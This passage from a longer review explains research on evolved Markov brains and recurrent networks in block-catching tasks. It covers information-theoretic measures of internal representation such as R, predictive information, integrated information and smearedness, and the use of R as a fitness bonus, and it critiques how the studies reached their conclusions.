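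They offer this as speculation, and part of their reasoning is circular. They tentatively attribute the Markov brains' better performance to better representation, but also attribute the higher R to better performance. Either explanation could be right, or performance and representation could promote each other, and a correlation between final values can't show which is true.

The way R was measured in neural networks may also explain the missing correlation. Every value was reduced to 0 or 1, so if good networks stored information in finer differences, the measurement could have hidden a real correlation.

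In their methods section, Marstaller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, for which they show no data, in which neural networks with fixed wiring kept roughly the same R while their fitness increased. They made the wiring evolvable partly to let the networks represent more. Their conclusion that R rises with fitness "independently of the system used" can therefore cover only the two systems they went on to compare.

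They also expect R to predict an agent's long-term success. The 2013 results don't test this, because R and performance were measured on the same brain at the same point in evolution. A test would measure R early in each run and check whether lines with high R went on to outperform lines with lower R that were performing equally well at the time.

### How much the sensors explain

If evolved brains rely on stored information, their sensors should account for less of what they do. Marstaller and colleagues checked this with a quantity called predictive information, the mutual information between the sensors at one step and the motors at the next:

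I_pred = I(S_t : A_t+1),

where A stands for the state of the two motor nodes. The rest of the motors' entropy is the part that the sensors leave unexplained:

H_unpred = H(A_t+1) − I_pred.

Two binary motors have at most 2 bits of entropy, so the two parts together can never exceed 2 bits.

If an agent has one sensor that fires at random on half of all steps and one motor that copies it, I_pred is 1 bit and H_unpred is 0. With the gate from the earlier example, the motor instead fires at every second detection. It is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The motor never fires after a step with the sensor off, and it fires half the time after a step with the sensor on. This leaves 0.5 bits unexplained on average, so I_pred is 0.31 bits. Because the gate is deterministic, the unexplained half-bit must come from the hidden node.

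As Markov brains evolved, I_pred rose at first and then fell. H_unpred grew, while the total entropy of the motors stayed fairly constant. The brains' moves therefore came to depend less on the latest sensor reading and more on the state of the other nodes, which fits a task that requires memory.

The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. Their I_pred rose slightly overall, and Marstaller and colleagues report that H_unpred also grew, but less strongly than in Markov brains. If both grew, so did their sum, the entropy of the motors. Some of the increase in H_unpred could then mean only that the networks moved in more varied ways, so the increase would be poor evidence that they had come to rely on internal states.

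A rise in H_unpred also doesn't show that the internal states involved are about the environment. A hidden node that switches on and off at alternate steps could drive a motor and raise H_unpred while adding nothing to R. Marstaller and colleagues mention that the motors might also respond to earlier sensor readings. They point out that sensor nodes can't store anything, so a delayed response would still have to pass through internal nodes. Together, R and H_unpred show that evolved Markov brains contain information about the block and that something inside them steers the agent, but not that the same node states do both. *A Tale of Two Animats* similarly notes that the rise in R suggests a link with fitness but not that the representations cause the behaviour.

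### The 2018 repetition

In 2018, Hintze and colleagues returned to the question by comparing three types of network, with 400 populations of each. The first was again the Markov brain. The second was the recurrent neural network (RNN), in which four sensors and ten memory nodes all feed into two motors and ten new memory values. The new memory values become inputs at the next step. The third was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which engineers designed for tasks that need memory. It keeps a second set of stored values, and its weights determine how much old content to keep and how much new to add. The wiring of RNNs and LSTMs is fixed, so evolution could change only their weights.

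| Network | Perfect performers out of 400 | Share | R over the generations, in runs that ended perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov brain | 154 | 38.5% | Rose |
| LSTM | 64 | 16% | Rose |
| RNN | 130 | 32.5% | Changed only slightly |

RNNs and LSTMs improved faster at first but had slightly more trouble reaching a perfect score. Performance had mostly levelled off by generation 7,500, so a lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the low count for LSTMs.

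Markov brains succeeded about four times as often as in 2013. The world, the fitness formula and the mutation rates had all changed, so the improvement has no single obvious cause.

Hintze and colleagues plotted R over time, averaged across 30 randomly chosen lines of each type that ended in a perfect performer. The curves confirm that R rises as Markov brains evolve toward perfect performance, and show the same for LSTMs. They can't confirm the correlation of 0.55 across runs, because all the selected runs ended with the same performance. The evidence for that correlation is still the 2013 experiment.

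The RNNs resemble the fixed-wiring networks in the 2013 remark, and Hintze and colleagues suggest why R changes so little in them. An RNN is built to retain information, so it probably carries some about its environment before it evolves at all. Even with random weights, its recurrent connections carry forward traces of earlier sensor readings, which count towards R if they add any information about the environment to the current reading. The RNN then has to evolve a way to use these traces. A random Markov brain, by contrast, has few gates and must first evolve the capacity to store information.

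If this is right, a flat R doesn't mean that a network represents little, and a rising R partly reflects how little the network represented at the start. A flat R alone is not enough to tell whether the agent failed to improve or learned to use information its network already held.

The RNN results also count against the explanation that Marstaller and colleagues gave for their neural networks. RNNs use the same weighted sums and S-shaped curve, yet nearly a third of their populations reached perfect performance, about twice the share of the LSTMs. The comparison is loose because the 2018 version of the task may be easier, but the curve itself doesn't prevent a neural network from solving this kind of problem. Having to evolve the loops that an RNN starts with may have held the 2013 networks back more.

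### Mutual information in an earlier experiment

An earlier, very different simulation had already shown that a measure can rise over generations without a corresponding link to performance. Yerushalmi and Teicher (2008), in *Inevitable Evolutionary Temporal Elements in Neural Processing*, evolved virtual organisms that grew from a single cell into small bodies with sensory cells, motor cells and spiking neurons. The organisms reproduced when they touched a member of the opposite sex, so selection favoured those that could find mates.

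Yerushalmi and Teicher calculated the mutual information between the organisms' surroundings and the activity of pairs of neurons. They described that activity in four ways: by the strength of the correlation between the two neurons' spikes, by the time lag between them, by both together, and by the neurons' firing rates. When they held each organism still and switched it between two fixed scenes, the three measures based on timing rose over the generations, but the one based on firing rates did not. When the organisms moved freely and the environment was described by whether more potential mates lay to the left or to the right, all four measures rose. The experimenter's description of the environment can therefore affect which measures increase, and calculating R also requires choosing such a description.

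Yerushalmi and Teicher then compared the measures with the mate-finding performance of 1,156 organisms. Only the measure based on the correlation between spikes was significantly related to performance. They suggest that the other measures may have risen as a side effect.

Unlike R, these measures do not discount what the sensors currently show. A neuron that merely relays the smell of a nearby mate would score highly, and so would the camera's memory. However, they capture information in the relative timing of spikes, which R misses when M is the pattern of node values at a single step.

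Yerushalmi and Teicher also intervened on the networks by adding random delays to the signals between neurons, and measured how much performance fell. The loss grew over the generations in all ten evolutionary sessions, so the later organisms depended more on precise timing. This is evidence about what a network uses, which no measure of correlation can provide by itself. However, it concerns timing in general, not the specific information about mates that they had measured.

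### Integrated information

Researchers have also tracked integrated information, written Φ, in evolving Markov brains. Φ comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how much information a whole network carries from one step to the next beyond what its parts carry separately. The calculation considers every way of dividing the network and uses the division with the weakest connections between parts. A single isolated node would make Φ zero for the whole network, so researchers usually report Φ for the "main complex", the group of nodes with the highest value.

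The number of possible divisions grows extremely fast, from 5 for three nodes to 115,975 for ten. A cheaper version, Φ_atom, uses only the division into single nodes:

Φ_atom = Σ H(X_t^i | X_t+1^i) − H(X_t | X_t+1),

where X is the state of the whole network and X^i the state of node i. The first term adds up how uncertain each node's previous state is, given only that node's present state. The second is the uncertainty about the previous state of the whole network, given its whole present state.

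Two nodes with random starting values show how this differs from R. If the nodes swap values at every step, neither node's present value reveals its own previous one, so the first term is 2 bits. The two present values together reveal both previous values, so the second term is 0 and Φ_atom is 2 bits. If each node instead keeps its value, Φ_atom is 0. But the swapping nodes would have an R of 0 if their values were unrelated to the environment, while a node that keeps its value can add a full bit to R if it stores a block's direction. Φ is calculated without a list of environmental features, so it can't show whether a network's activity is about anything outside it. Edlund and colleagues note that a dreaming brain could have a high Φ.

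Their agents had to get through a series of walls, each with a single door. A signal in each doorway showed whether the next door lay to the right, but it vanished as soon as the agent stepped out, so the agent had to store one bit to make use of it. Without that signal, no agent could exceed 70% of the maximum score. Edlund and colleagues evolved 64 populations for 50,000 generations and calculated how several measures correlated with final fitness:

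| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | Integration across the weakest division | 0.94 |
| Φ_atom | Integration across single nodes | 0.78 |
| I_pred | Information from sensors to the next action | 0.63 |
| Total information | Everything the network carries from one step to the next | 0.34 |

The correlation for Φ is much stronger than the 0.55 for R, but Edlund and colleagues did not calculate R. The two figures come from different tasks and different brains, so they don't show that Φ is the better guide to performance.

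The positive result for I_pred is surprising because I_pred fell in the block-catching brains. Edlund and colleagues argue that it must eventually fail as an indicator of fitness as agents rely more on memory. If an agent steered entirely by memory, any match between its sensors and its next action would be accidental. Block-catching probably depends more on memory than the maze task does. A maze agent can react directly to most walls and needs only one stored bit, whereas a block-catching agent has to combine readings from different times to identify a block's direction.

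Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 populations and 60,000 generations. The correlation between Φ and fitness across populations was 0.79, lower than the 0.94 found in the original experiment. Within single lines of descent, the correlation averaged 0.69 and varied widely.

Their plots suggest a reason. At each level of fitness there was a minimum Φ below which no agents appeared, and this minimum rose with fitness. There was no corresponding maximum, because the simulation did not penalize extra complexity. A measure with a minimum but no maximum at each fitness level correlates strongly with fitness only when most agents lie near the minimum. In the maze, the minimum I_pred also rose with fitness. R might behave in the same way, with each level of performance requiring some minimum of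 stored information and any surplus doing no harm. That would fit a moderate correlation like the one in Markov brains, but a correlation coefficient alone can't show whether such a minimum exists.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a control that the 2013 study of R by Marstaller and colleagues lacked. They let 64 populations evolve normally for 45,000 generations, by which time the best agent had a fitness of 91% and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. They then chose parents at random. Within 1,000 generations the highest fitness had dropped to 0.03%, and that agent's Φ was 0.12 bits. Selection had therefore been keeping Φ up. The random networks in the 2013 study show how much R a brain has by chance at the start, but not what would happen to R over thousands of generations of mutation without selection.

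In the 2013 block-catching experiment, an integration measure related to Φ_atom but simpler rose by nearly the same amount in Markov brains and neural networks, although the Markov brains performed better and relied more on their internal states. Marstaller and colleagues concluded that this measure indicates little about a system's capacity for memory.

*A Tale of Two Animats* describes an even clearer case, from a simpler block-catching task. Of the 13 strains with perfect scores, only six had evolved recurrent connections. In a feedforward brain, where signals never return to a node they have passed through, Φ is zero. Such a brain can still have a positive R if a hidden node passes on the previous sensor reading. The same kind of agent evolved more integrated brains when the task was harder and required more memory. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability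 of simulated animats* describes this as a general pattern: the rise in Φ depends on how complex the environment is relative to what the agent's sensors can take in.

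## What do evolved brains represent, where, and for how long?

An average R of about 0.6 bits does not reveal whether a brain stores the size of a block, its direction, or a little of each. To find out, Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for one concept at a time, putting a single bit of the environment in place of the joint variable E:

| Symbol | Formula | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| R_hit | I(E₀:M\|S) | Whether any sensor is active |
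| R_LR | I(E₁:M\|S) | Whether the block is to the left or right |
| R_4/2 | I(E₂:M\|S) | Whether the block is large or small |
| R_+/− | I(E₃:M\|S) | Whether the block is moving left or right |

R_hit can exceed zero only when E₀ comes from a different time step than the sensor states. Each of the other R values is at most 1 bit.

They divided the internal states in the same way. For example, I(E₁:M₁₂|S) is the number of bits of information that node 12 alone gives about which side the block is on, beyond what the sensors give.

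These smaller values need not add up to the total. If the sensors are blank and two nodes both store the block's size, each node has an R of 1 bit, but so does the pair. The total can also be larger than the sum. Suppose a node is on only when a small block is moving left or a large block is moving right. Its R is 0 for size and 0 for direction, since it is equally likely to be on for either size and for either direction. Yet the node carries 1 bit about size and direction together, because it narrows four equally likely combinations to two.

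### Inside a perfect brain

Marstaller and colleagues analyzed one Markov brain that got all 80 trials right, the one whose hidden node 6 works as a latch. They began with a causal diagram, with an arrow from each node a gate reads to each node that gate writes to. They left out idle nodes, which no gate writes to. Experimenters can also find idle nodes with a "knock-out" test, forcing a node to 0 and then to 1 and checking whether performance changes. This brain used six of its ten hidden nodes (4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 12). The sensors are nodes 0 to 3, with 0 and 3 at the outer ends, and the motors are nodes 14 and 15.

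The diagram shows which nodes affect which, but not how. Because all the gates are deterministic, Marstaller and colleagues could make a table of the brain's next state for every possible current state. They gave this table to a program that simplifies logic, which produced one rule for each of the eight working nodes, using only AND, OR and NOT.

Node 4 takes the opposite of node 5's value when sensor 2 is off, and copies node 6 when sensor 2 is on. Node 4 also clears the latch at node 6. So if a signal at sensor 0 has switched node 6 on, and a block then reaches sensor 2, node 4 comes on at the next step and node 6 goes off at the step after that.

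Motor 15 uses what the latch has stored. While node 4 is off, the motor comes on if sensor 0 and node 6 differ, either because a signal has just arrived or because an earlier one has gone. It also comes on whenever sensor 3 is active and node 7 is off. Comparing a present reading with a stored one is the basic way to detect movement, though the rule alone doesn't prove that this brain uses it for that purpose. The rule does show that a single node can both retain a past signal and steer the agent, which the averages of R and unpredicted motor entropy could not establish.

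Motor 14 also works as memory, because it keeps its previous value while sensor 2 and node 10 are both on. Nodes 5, 7 and 10 read it, so the brain's internal states depend on its last movement command. Marstaller and colleagues compare this to kinesthesia, the sense of one's own motion. An agent in this task needs something like this to tell a block's motion from its own. Edlund and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in one of their maze agents, where memory depended on a feedback loop between the two motors and one hidden node. The hidden node was on by default, which amounted to an expectation that the next door signal would point left.

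### Why complete rules can still be obscure

The eight rules are enough to predict everything the brain will do for any sequence of sensor readings. Even so, Marstaller and colleagues call designs like this "epistemically opaque", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, and say we should expect evolution to produce designs we don't understand at a fundamental level.

Each rule is easy to read, but what it means for node 6 to be on depends on the recent history of almost the whole brain. The node's value depends on sensor 0, node 4 and node 6 itself one step earlier. Going back two steps adds sensor 2 and node 5, and going back three adds nodes 10 and 12 and motor 14. By four steps back, the value can depend on all four sensors, all six working hidden nodes and motor 14. This history also depends on the world, since the agent's movements affect what its sensors detect next.

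A shorter set of rules might exist that would make the strategy clearer, but there may be no practical way to find it, because computer scientists believe that finding the smallest logic network for a given table is computationally intractable.

Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) had the same problem with a different method. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, they traced which nodes predict which other nodes one step later in three Markov brains that caught and avoided blocks perfectly. In the most complex brain, signals took up to five steps to get from the sensors to the motors. The resulting diagram was not enough to infer an algorithm, partly because the computation changed as the block fell.

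R can be useful here because it can be calculated without understanding the brain's logic. Marstaller and colleagues calculated R for each concept in each key node of the perfect brain and its ancestors. Some nodes came to represent mainly one concept, while others represented several. The amounts also changed over the generations, so a node's role in an ancestor could differ from its role in the final brain. These results come from one lineage, and other perfect brains might have distributed the concepts differently.

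### How far back the information reaches

The internal states may say more about where the block was a moment ago than about where it is now. To check, Marstaller and colleagues compared the present internal states with earlier states of the environment:

R_t = I(E_t : M_t | S_t)

R_t−1 = I(E_t−1 : M_t | S_t)

Only the environment moves back in time. The internal states and the sensors both stay in the present.

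In both Markov brains and neural networks, R was larger at one step back than at zero, peaked at two steps, and fell at three. The values for zero, one and two steps all rose during evolution. Marstaller and colleagues explain the peak by the time it takes to process a signal. An agent needs at least two steps to work out which way a block is moving, and it must decide soon afterwards to reach the right place in time.

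This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a block's direction and size never change during a trial. A node therefore carries as much information about their values two steps ago as about their current values. Apart from small effects at the start of a trial, the differences between the lags must come from the two concepts that do change, which are the side the block is on and whether a sensor is active.

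A peak at two steps can arise in a very simple circuit. Imagine a sensor that is on half the time and that keeps its state from one step to the next with a probability of 0.9. Hidden node A copies the sensor, and hidden node B copies A, so A holds the reading from one step ago and B the reading from two steps ago. If the only concept is sensor contact, the values in bits are as follows:

| Steps back | Uncertainty given the current sensor | Uncertainty given A and B too | R |
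|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

R rises at first because the current sensor reading predicts older contacts less well, so the nodes can add more information. It falls at three steps because the nodes no longer store the reading from that time and only make it easier to guess. The pattern in the evolved networks therefore supports the claim that they retain information from more than one step back. It is weaker evidence that they were working out the block's direction, since the circuit with two copying nodes shows the same pattern without doing so.

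### What evolves and what forms during a trial

Marstaller and colleagues hold that evolution shapes an agent's capacity to represent, while the representations themselves form during its lifetime as it observes and interacts with its environment. A genome specifies gates but contains nothing about the particular block that is falling. For example, evolution produced the latch at node 6, but the latch needs a signal at sensor 0 to switch on.

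Lagged R supports this only indirectly, because it averages over whole trials. Comparing early and late parts of a block's fall is a more direct test, and Bohm and colleagues did this in a harder version of the task. Their agents met blocks of three sizes moving in two directions, and had to catch all the smallest blocks and the medium ones moving right. Bohm and colleagues measured how well the hidden nodes predicted features of the block, first over the whole fall and then over its last quarter. They did not subtract the information in the sensors, so the results are not values of R.

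The nodes generally predicted more in the last quarter of a trial, as they should if information builds up during it. In one brain, a single node came to predict the block's direction. But many features were still hard to predict from the nodes late in the block's fall, even though the brains made no mistakes.

The simplest of the three brains suggests why. By the last quarter of the fall, the agent had already positioned itself correctly, and its hidden nodes reliably encoded only which way it should keep moving. Any information they might have held about the block's size was gone. An agent needs that information only until it has decided whether to catch the block, so a skilled brain may hold it briefly and then lose it without performing worse. Averaging over the whole fall would make such a brain appear to represent size poorly.

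### Concentrated and smeared information

In their 2018 comparison of Markov brains, LSTMs and RNNs, Hintze and colleagues extended the node-by-node analysis to hundreds of brains. For each one they filled in a matrix with a row for each concept (size, direction and side) and a column for each of the ten hidden nodes. Each entry is the R of one node for one concept, or

M_ij = I(E_i : M_j | S),

where the M_j in brackets is the state of node j.

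Hintze and colleagues expected that a brain designed by hand would probably use one node per concept and leave the others free for computation, so most entries of its matrix would be zero. Evolved brains followed this pattern less closely. To measure the difference, they defined smearedness, which adds up the overlaps between entries, where the overlap of two entries is the smaller of the two.

If a node holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 bits about side and 0.3 bits about size, direction overlaps with side and with size by 0.2 bits each, and side overlaps with size by 0.3 bits. The node's total is the sum of these overlaps, 0.7 bits. A node that holds a full bit about one concept and nothing about the others has a total of 0.

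One can add up overlaps between concepts within each node, as in this example, or between nodes within each concept. A second node makes the difference visible:

| | Node A | Node B | Overlap between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Size | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overlap between concepts | 0.7 | 0.1 | |

Adding along the bottom row gives 0.8 bits of overlap between concepts within nodes, and adding down the last column gives 0.6 bits of overlap between nodes within concepts. The names "node-smearedness" and "concept-smearedness" in the 2018 article's text do not match its formulas, so it is safer to identify the two versions by what they add up. Kirkpatrick reports that the two versions broadly correlate.

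Both versions are sums, so they grow with the amount of information as well as with how widely it is spread. Doubling every entry in the matrix doubles the smearedness. Smearedness is zero both for a brain that represents nothing and for a brain with one concept per node. The matrix also omits information that is available only from several nodes in combination, which Bohm and colleagues found to be common in evolved Markov brains.

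Among brains with perfect performance, Markov brains had the least smeared representations by either version of the measure and RNNs the most, with LSTMs in between. In Markov brains, particular hidden nodes came to represent the direction of the block early in evolution. RNNs used more or less all their hidden nodes to represent it. LSTMs had a few nodes that represented specific concepts and others that held additional, smeared information, and the strengths of these representations kept changing over the generations.

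Hintze and colleagues suggest that wiring may explain this. A Markov brain starts with few connections, and a mutation to one gate directly affects only the nodes that the gate writes to. In RNNs and LSTMs, nearly everything connects to everything else, so information spreads easily and a change to one weight can alter what many nodes hold.

### Sensor noise

Smearing might make a brain fragile, since a disturbance to one node would affect several concepts at once. Hintze and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the sensors of brains that had already evolved. At each step, each sensor had a fixed probability of showing a random 0 or 1 instead of its true reading. Half of these random values are correct by chance, so a noise level of 20% corrupts about 10% of readings. They ran each brain 20 times at each noise level and averaged its performance.

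Markov brains were the most robust to noise, followed by LSTMs and then RNNs. The order for smearedness was the reverse, which Hintze and colleagues took as a sign that smeared representations make brains more vulnerable to noise.

The evidence for that link is weak. The trend line in their plot passes through only three points, each the average for one type of network. If robustness to noise and smearedness were unrelated, three types would still fall in exactly opposite orders one time in six. The types also differ in many other ways, including how their nodes compute. A better test would compare more and less smeared brains of the same type, or alter smearedness and see whether robustness changed.

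The order might also depend on the conditions in which the networks developed. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) describes continuous-time recurrent networks that performed best with some noise, typically about as much as they had in training. RNNs that evolved with noisy sensors might therefore have done better in the 2018 test. Noise in training can also change how a network stores information. According to *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, it favours neurons that stay far below their activation threshold, where noise can't switch them on, until the network needs them. Fewer active neurons do not necessarily mean less overlap between concepts, but the result suggests that the type of network alone does not determine how much they overlap.

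Hintze and colleagues also drew conclusions about deep learning, which trains many-layered networks by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to their weights to reduce error. They noted that tiny changes to an image can make such networks misclassify it, and suggested that smeared information might be the cause. They speculated that it might also explain "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones. They wrote that deep-learned image classifiers might be the wrong basis for machines that exist and act in time.

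These opinions date from 2018, and the experiment did not test them. All three types of network evolved by the same kind of genetic algorithm, not by gradient descent. Hintze and colleagues acknowledged this, explaining that they had no deep learning method for Markov brains and were unsure how to apply deep learning to the block-catching task at all.

Later work on trained networks gives less reason for that pessimism. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that RNNs that learn from rewards can acquire internal states resembling beliefs about hidden features of a task. To measure the length of the networks' memory directly, the experimenters let a network settle, presented one odour signal, and counted the steps until its activity returned almost exactly to the resting state. Unlike lagged R, this count includes any trace of the signal, whether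 or not it is informative about the environment. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) have since developed a way to find "information relays", the nodes that pass information from a network's input to its output. They found that the pattern of relays differed between RNNs, LSTMs and a related design, the gated recurrent unit.

### Genetic programming trees

If full connectivity causes smearing, a funnel-shaped network should smear less. Kirkpatrick tested this with genetic programming trees, which are mathematical formulas that evolve. The leaves of a tree are inputs or constants, each branching point applies an operation such as addition or multiplication, and the root gives a single result.

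An ordinary tree has no memory, so Kirkpatrick compared three ways of adding it. A "GP-Forest" has a separate tree for every motor and every hidden node, or ten trees for two motors and eight hidden nodes. Each tree can read the sensors and the previous step's hidden values. A "GP-Vector" brain has one tree whose operations act on the whole list of node values at once. The third design is a Markov brain with mathematical operations instead of truth tables. Kirkpatrick evolved 400 populations of each for 40,000 generations on block-catching and the number discrimination task.

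| Result | GP-Forest | Markov brain with mathematical gates | GP-Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-catching performance | About equal to the Markov brain | About equal to the forest | Lowest |
| Number discrimination performance | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| R | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Smearedness in block-catching | Highest | Low | Low |
| Smearedness in number discrimination | High | Lowest | High |

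The forest did not condense information as Kirkpatrick had hoped. One likely reason is that, although each tree narrows to a single root, many trees can read the same sensors and hidden nodes, so the same information can end up at several roots. The GP-Vector brain's low smearedness in block-catching is not impressive, because that brain had the lowest R and therefore less information to smear.

Kirkpatrick still saw an advantage in trees, because the forests performed well and smeared far less than the RNNs in the 2018 study. That comparison is rough because the RNNs had ten hidden nodes and the forests eight, and extra nodes add terms to the sum. But the forests smeared more than the Markov brains and performed at least as well, which counts against a simple rule that less smearing makes a better brain.

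A further experiment by Kirkpatrick supports the same conclusion. It used MAP-Elites, a search method that sorts brains into bins, here by R and smearedness, and keeps the best performer in each. In block-catching, average performance peaked in the bin with an R of 0.8 to 1.0 bits and a smearedness of 3.6 to 4.5. In number discrimination, it peaked at 1.0 to 1.2 bits and a smearedness of 2.7 to 3.6. The best brains in both tasks had considerable overlap. The search scored correct decisions, not tolerance of faulty sensors, so some overlap could still help a brain solve a task while making it more fragile.

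## Does rewarding R produce better brains?

The correlation between R and performance in evolved Markov brains could be a by-product. Successful brains may simply have more gates and more feedback between nodes, which would tend to raise R even if the agents did not use the information it measures. One way to learn more is to have the genetic algorithm select partly for R. If the resulting populations catch more blocks than populations selected only for catching blocks, then R and success do not merely happen to rise together. Schossau and colleagues tried this in 2015, and Kirkpatrick later devoted most of a dissertation to the method, calling it R-augmentation.

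An experimenter who rewards R is intervening on evolution rather than on a finished brain, and so also selects for anything that tends to accompany R, such as extra gates. Any benefit therefore need not come from the stored information.

### The fitness bonus

In the block-catching experiments, ordinary fitness is 1.1 raised to the power C − I, where C is the number of correct decisions and I the number of incorrect ones. R-augmentation multiplies this score by a bonus between 1 and 2:

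W = 1.1^(C − I) × (1 + R/Rmax)

Rmax is the theoretical maximum of R, which Kirkpatrick usually sets at 3 bits for the block's size, side and direction. The sensors always reveal some of this information, so in practice no brain gets the full bonus.

Suppose brains A and B both get 50 of 64 trials right, but B has the higher R. Brain C has the same R as A but gets 51 right.

| Brain | Correct | R in bits | Ordinary fitness | Fitness with bonus |
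|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.3 | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| B | 50 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 40.2 |
| C | 51 | 0.3 | 37.4 | 41.1 |

Without the bonus, A and B can expect the same number of offspring. With it, B can expect 18% more than A, though still slightly fewer than C. An extra 0.6 bits of R therefore raises fitness a little less than correcting one mistake does. Even the full bonus, which would double a brain's fitness, raises it less than correcting four mistakes would, so a brain with high R that catches badly can still expect fewer offspring than one that catches well.

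The size of the advantage matters because a brain's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Kirkpatrick points out that the bonus may have less effect under tournament selection, where the fitter of two brains is chosen no matter how small the difference.

### Keeping a memory before it is useful

Schossau and colleagues tried to fix a general weakness of genetic algorithms, which can get stuck at a moderately good solution when the route to a better one leads through worse ones. R-augmentation might help with a related problem, which is that populations lose mutations that would be useful later.

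Suppose a mutation gives a brain a gate that stores the block's direction in a hidden node, but no gate connected to a motor reads that node. The agent moves exactly as before, so ordinary selection neither favors nor disfavors the new gate. It survives or disappears by chance, through genetic drift. If it survives long enough, a second mutation may connect the node to a motor, and performance then improves.

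In a population of 100, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1% chance of spreading to every member. If the same mutation raises R from 0.3 to 0.4 bits, the bonus gives it an advantage of about 3%, and its chance of spreading rises to about 6%, according to a standard formula from population genetics. These figures are rough because each new genome also carries about 25 other mutations, but they show how a modest bonus could keep many more partly evolved memories in the population. Kirkpatrick calls this exaptation, the biological term for a trait that evolves for one reason and later serves another.

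The bonus helps much less when a mutation makes the agent worse before it can get better. One extra mistake divides fitness by 1.21, and a brain that starts with an R of 0.3 bits would have to gain almost 0.7 bits in the same step to offset that loss. If the formula helps evolution, it probably helps mainly where mutations leave performance unchanged.

### The 2015 comparison

Schossau and colleagues tested eight measures as bonuses, with 128 runs for each. The comparison matters because a bonus for any kind of elaborate brain might have worked as well as a bonus for R, in which case R's success would have little to do with knowledge of the world.

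Rewarding R did help in block-catching. Kirkpatrick reports that it produced more brains that performed perfectly and higher performance in fewer generations, but that bonuses based on other measures also improved evolution. For two of the eight measures, sparseness and the Gamma Index (the share of possible connections that a network actually has), the results section of the 2015 article disagrees with its conclusions. The experiment therefore supports rewarding R but doesn't show that R has a special advantage over the other measures.

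It also tested R on only one of its two tasks, because the other, producing random-looking bits, has no environment to represent. R and its maximum would both be zero there, so calculating the bonus would require dividing zero by zero.

Schossau and colleagues also selected for R alone, with no reward for correct decisions. They show the block-catching results only in a graph and don't discuss them in the text, so the results have played little part in the argument for R-augmentation. The definition of R gives no reason to expect that selecting for it alone would produce good catchers. An agent that never moves could record the size and direction of blocks as they pass over its sensors and still get only 36 of the 80 trials right in the 2013 world. Selection for R might improve behaviour indirectly, since an agent has to get a block into view to learn about it, but nothing in R favours catching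 small blocks over large ones.

### Longer runs and other kinds of brain

Kirkpatrick repeated the basic comparison on a much larger scale, with 800 populations and 40,000 generations. Populations with the bonus improved faster and finished with higher average performance. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 1.88 × 10⁻⁶⁷), although with so many runs even a small difference would produce a tiny P value.

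A later experiment gives a better estimate of the benefit. After 20,000 generations, ordinary evolution produced brains that were right 97.4% of the time, averaged over 100 runs. The bonus for R added about one percentage point, when there was little room left for improvement. The larger benefit was speed, since populations with the bonus reached the same level much earlier.

The original experiments used logic gates, so Kirkpatrick tried four other types, running 500 populations for 10,000 generations in each condition. One type had probabilistic truth tables, another applied mathematical operations, and a third worked like a small neural network. The fourth, named after the NEAT method, applied a mathematical function to a weighted sum. With all four types, populations rewarded for R finished with higher average performance than those that weren't. With every type except the probabilistic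 gates, they were also ahead for at least 80% of the generations.

The bonus was less useful for some other designs. In the experiment with genetic programming trees, it raised R in all three designs, but only the GP-Vector brain, which had the lowest R without the bonus, became significantly better at block-catching. Markov brains with mathematical gates improved only a little. The GP-Forest, which already had the highest R, performed about the same as before. Kirkpatrick concluded that the method works only for systems that otherwise have trouble forming representations.

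The forests did not improve, which is evidence that more R does not always make brains better. This result fits the idea that a task needs a certain amount of stored information and that storing more does not improve performance.

Kirkpatrick found that recurrent neural networks (RNNs) also performed about equally well with and without the bonus, although earlier chapters of the dissertation describe the method as already shown to work for them. This is consistent with Hintze and colleagues' 2018 suggestion that an RNN probably holds information about its environment from the start and has to evolve a way to use it. If so, a bonus for holding more information would not address that problem.

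### Did the brains change, or the path to them?

To find out why the bonus works, Kirkpatrick compared the brains it produces with brains evolved without it. The experiment used "Buffet Brains", Markov brains that can evolve any combination of the five gate types. There were 500 runs with the bonus and 500 without. The runs with the bonus again reached better performance, and reached it sooner.

The brains in the two groups looked much alike and used the gate types in similar proportions. Kirkpatrick also counted the loops that let a network keep information, either from a node back to itself or from one node to another and back. These loops made up about 8% of the connections in both groups. The brains evolved with the bonus had about half a gate more on average, perhaps because gates that raise R survive before they improve performance.

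Kirkpatrick then measured how much each mutation along the lines of descent changed R and fitness. In ordinary runs, most of the mutations that mattered changed only fitness. With the bonus, they tended to bring larger changes in both. There also seemed to be fewer of these mutations, which could mean that each one achieved more. From this and the similarity of the finished brains, Kirkpatrick concluded that the improvement comes from evolutionary dynamics, the route evolution takes, rather than from a different type of brain.

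That conclusion is plausible, but the mutation data support it less strongly than they seem to. An algorithm that rewards R will retain mutations that raise R, so the lines of descent will contain more of them even if they never help an agent catch a block. A direct test would be to undo a mutation that had raised only R and check whether a later mutation that had improved performance still does so. Kirkpatrick acknowledges being unable to confirm that the bonus prevents useful mutations from being lost to drift.

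The comparison of structure could also miss differences between brains. It counts short loops but doesn't show what they store or whether anything reads them, so two brains with the same share of loops could remember very different things.

### Comparing two numbers

In block-catching, the agent moves, so its own behaviour determines much of what it learns. The number discrimination task, also called number comparison, removes that complication. Kirkpatrick and Hintze adapted it from experiments with animals and children.

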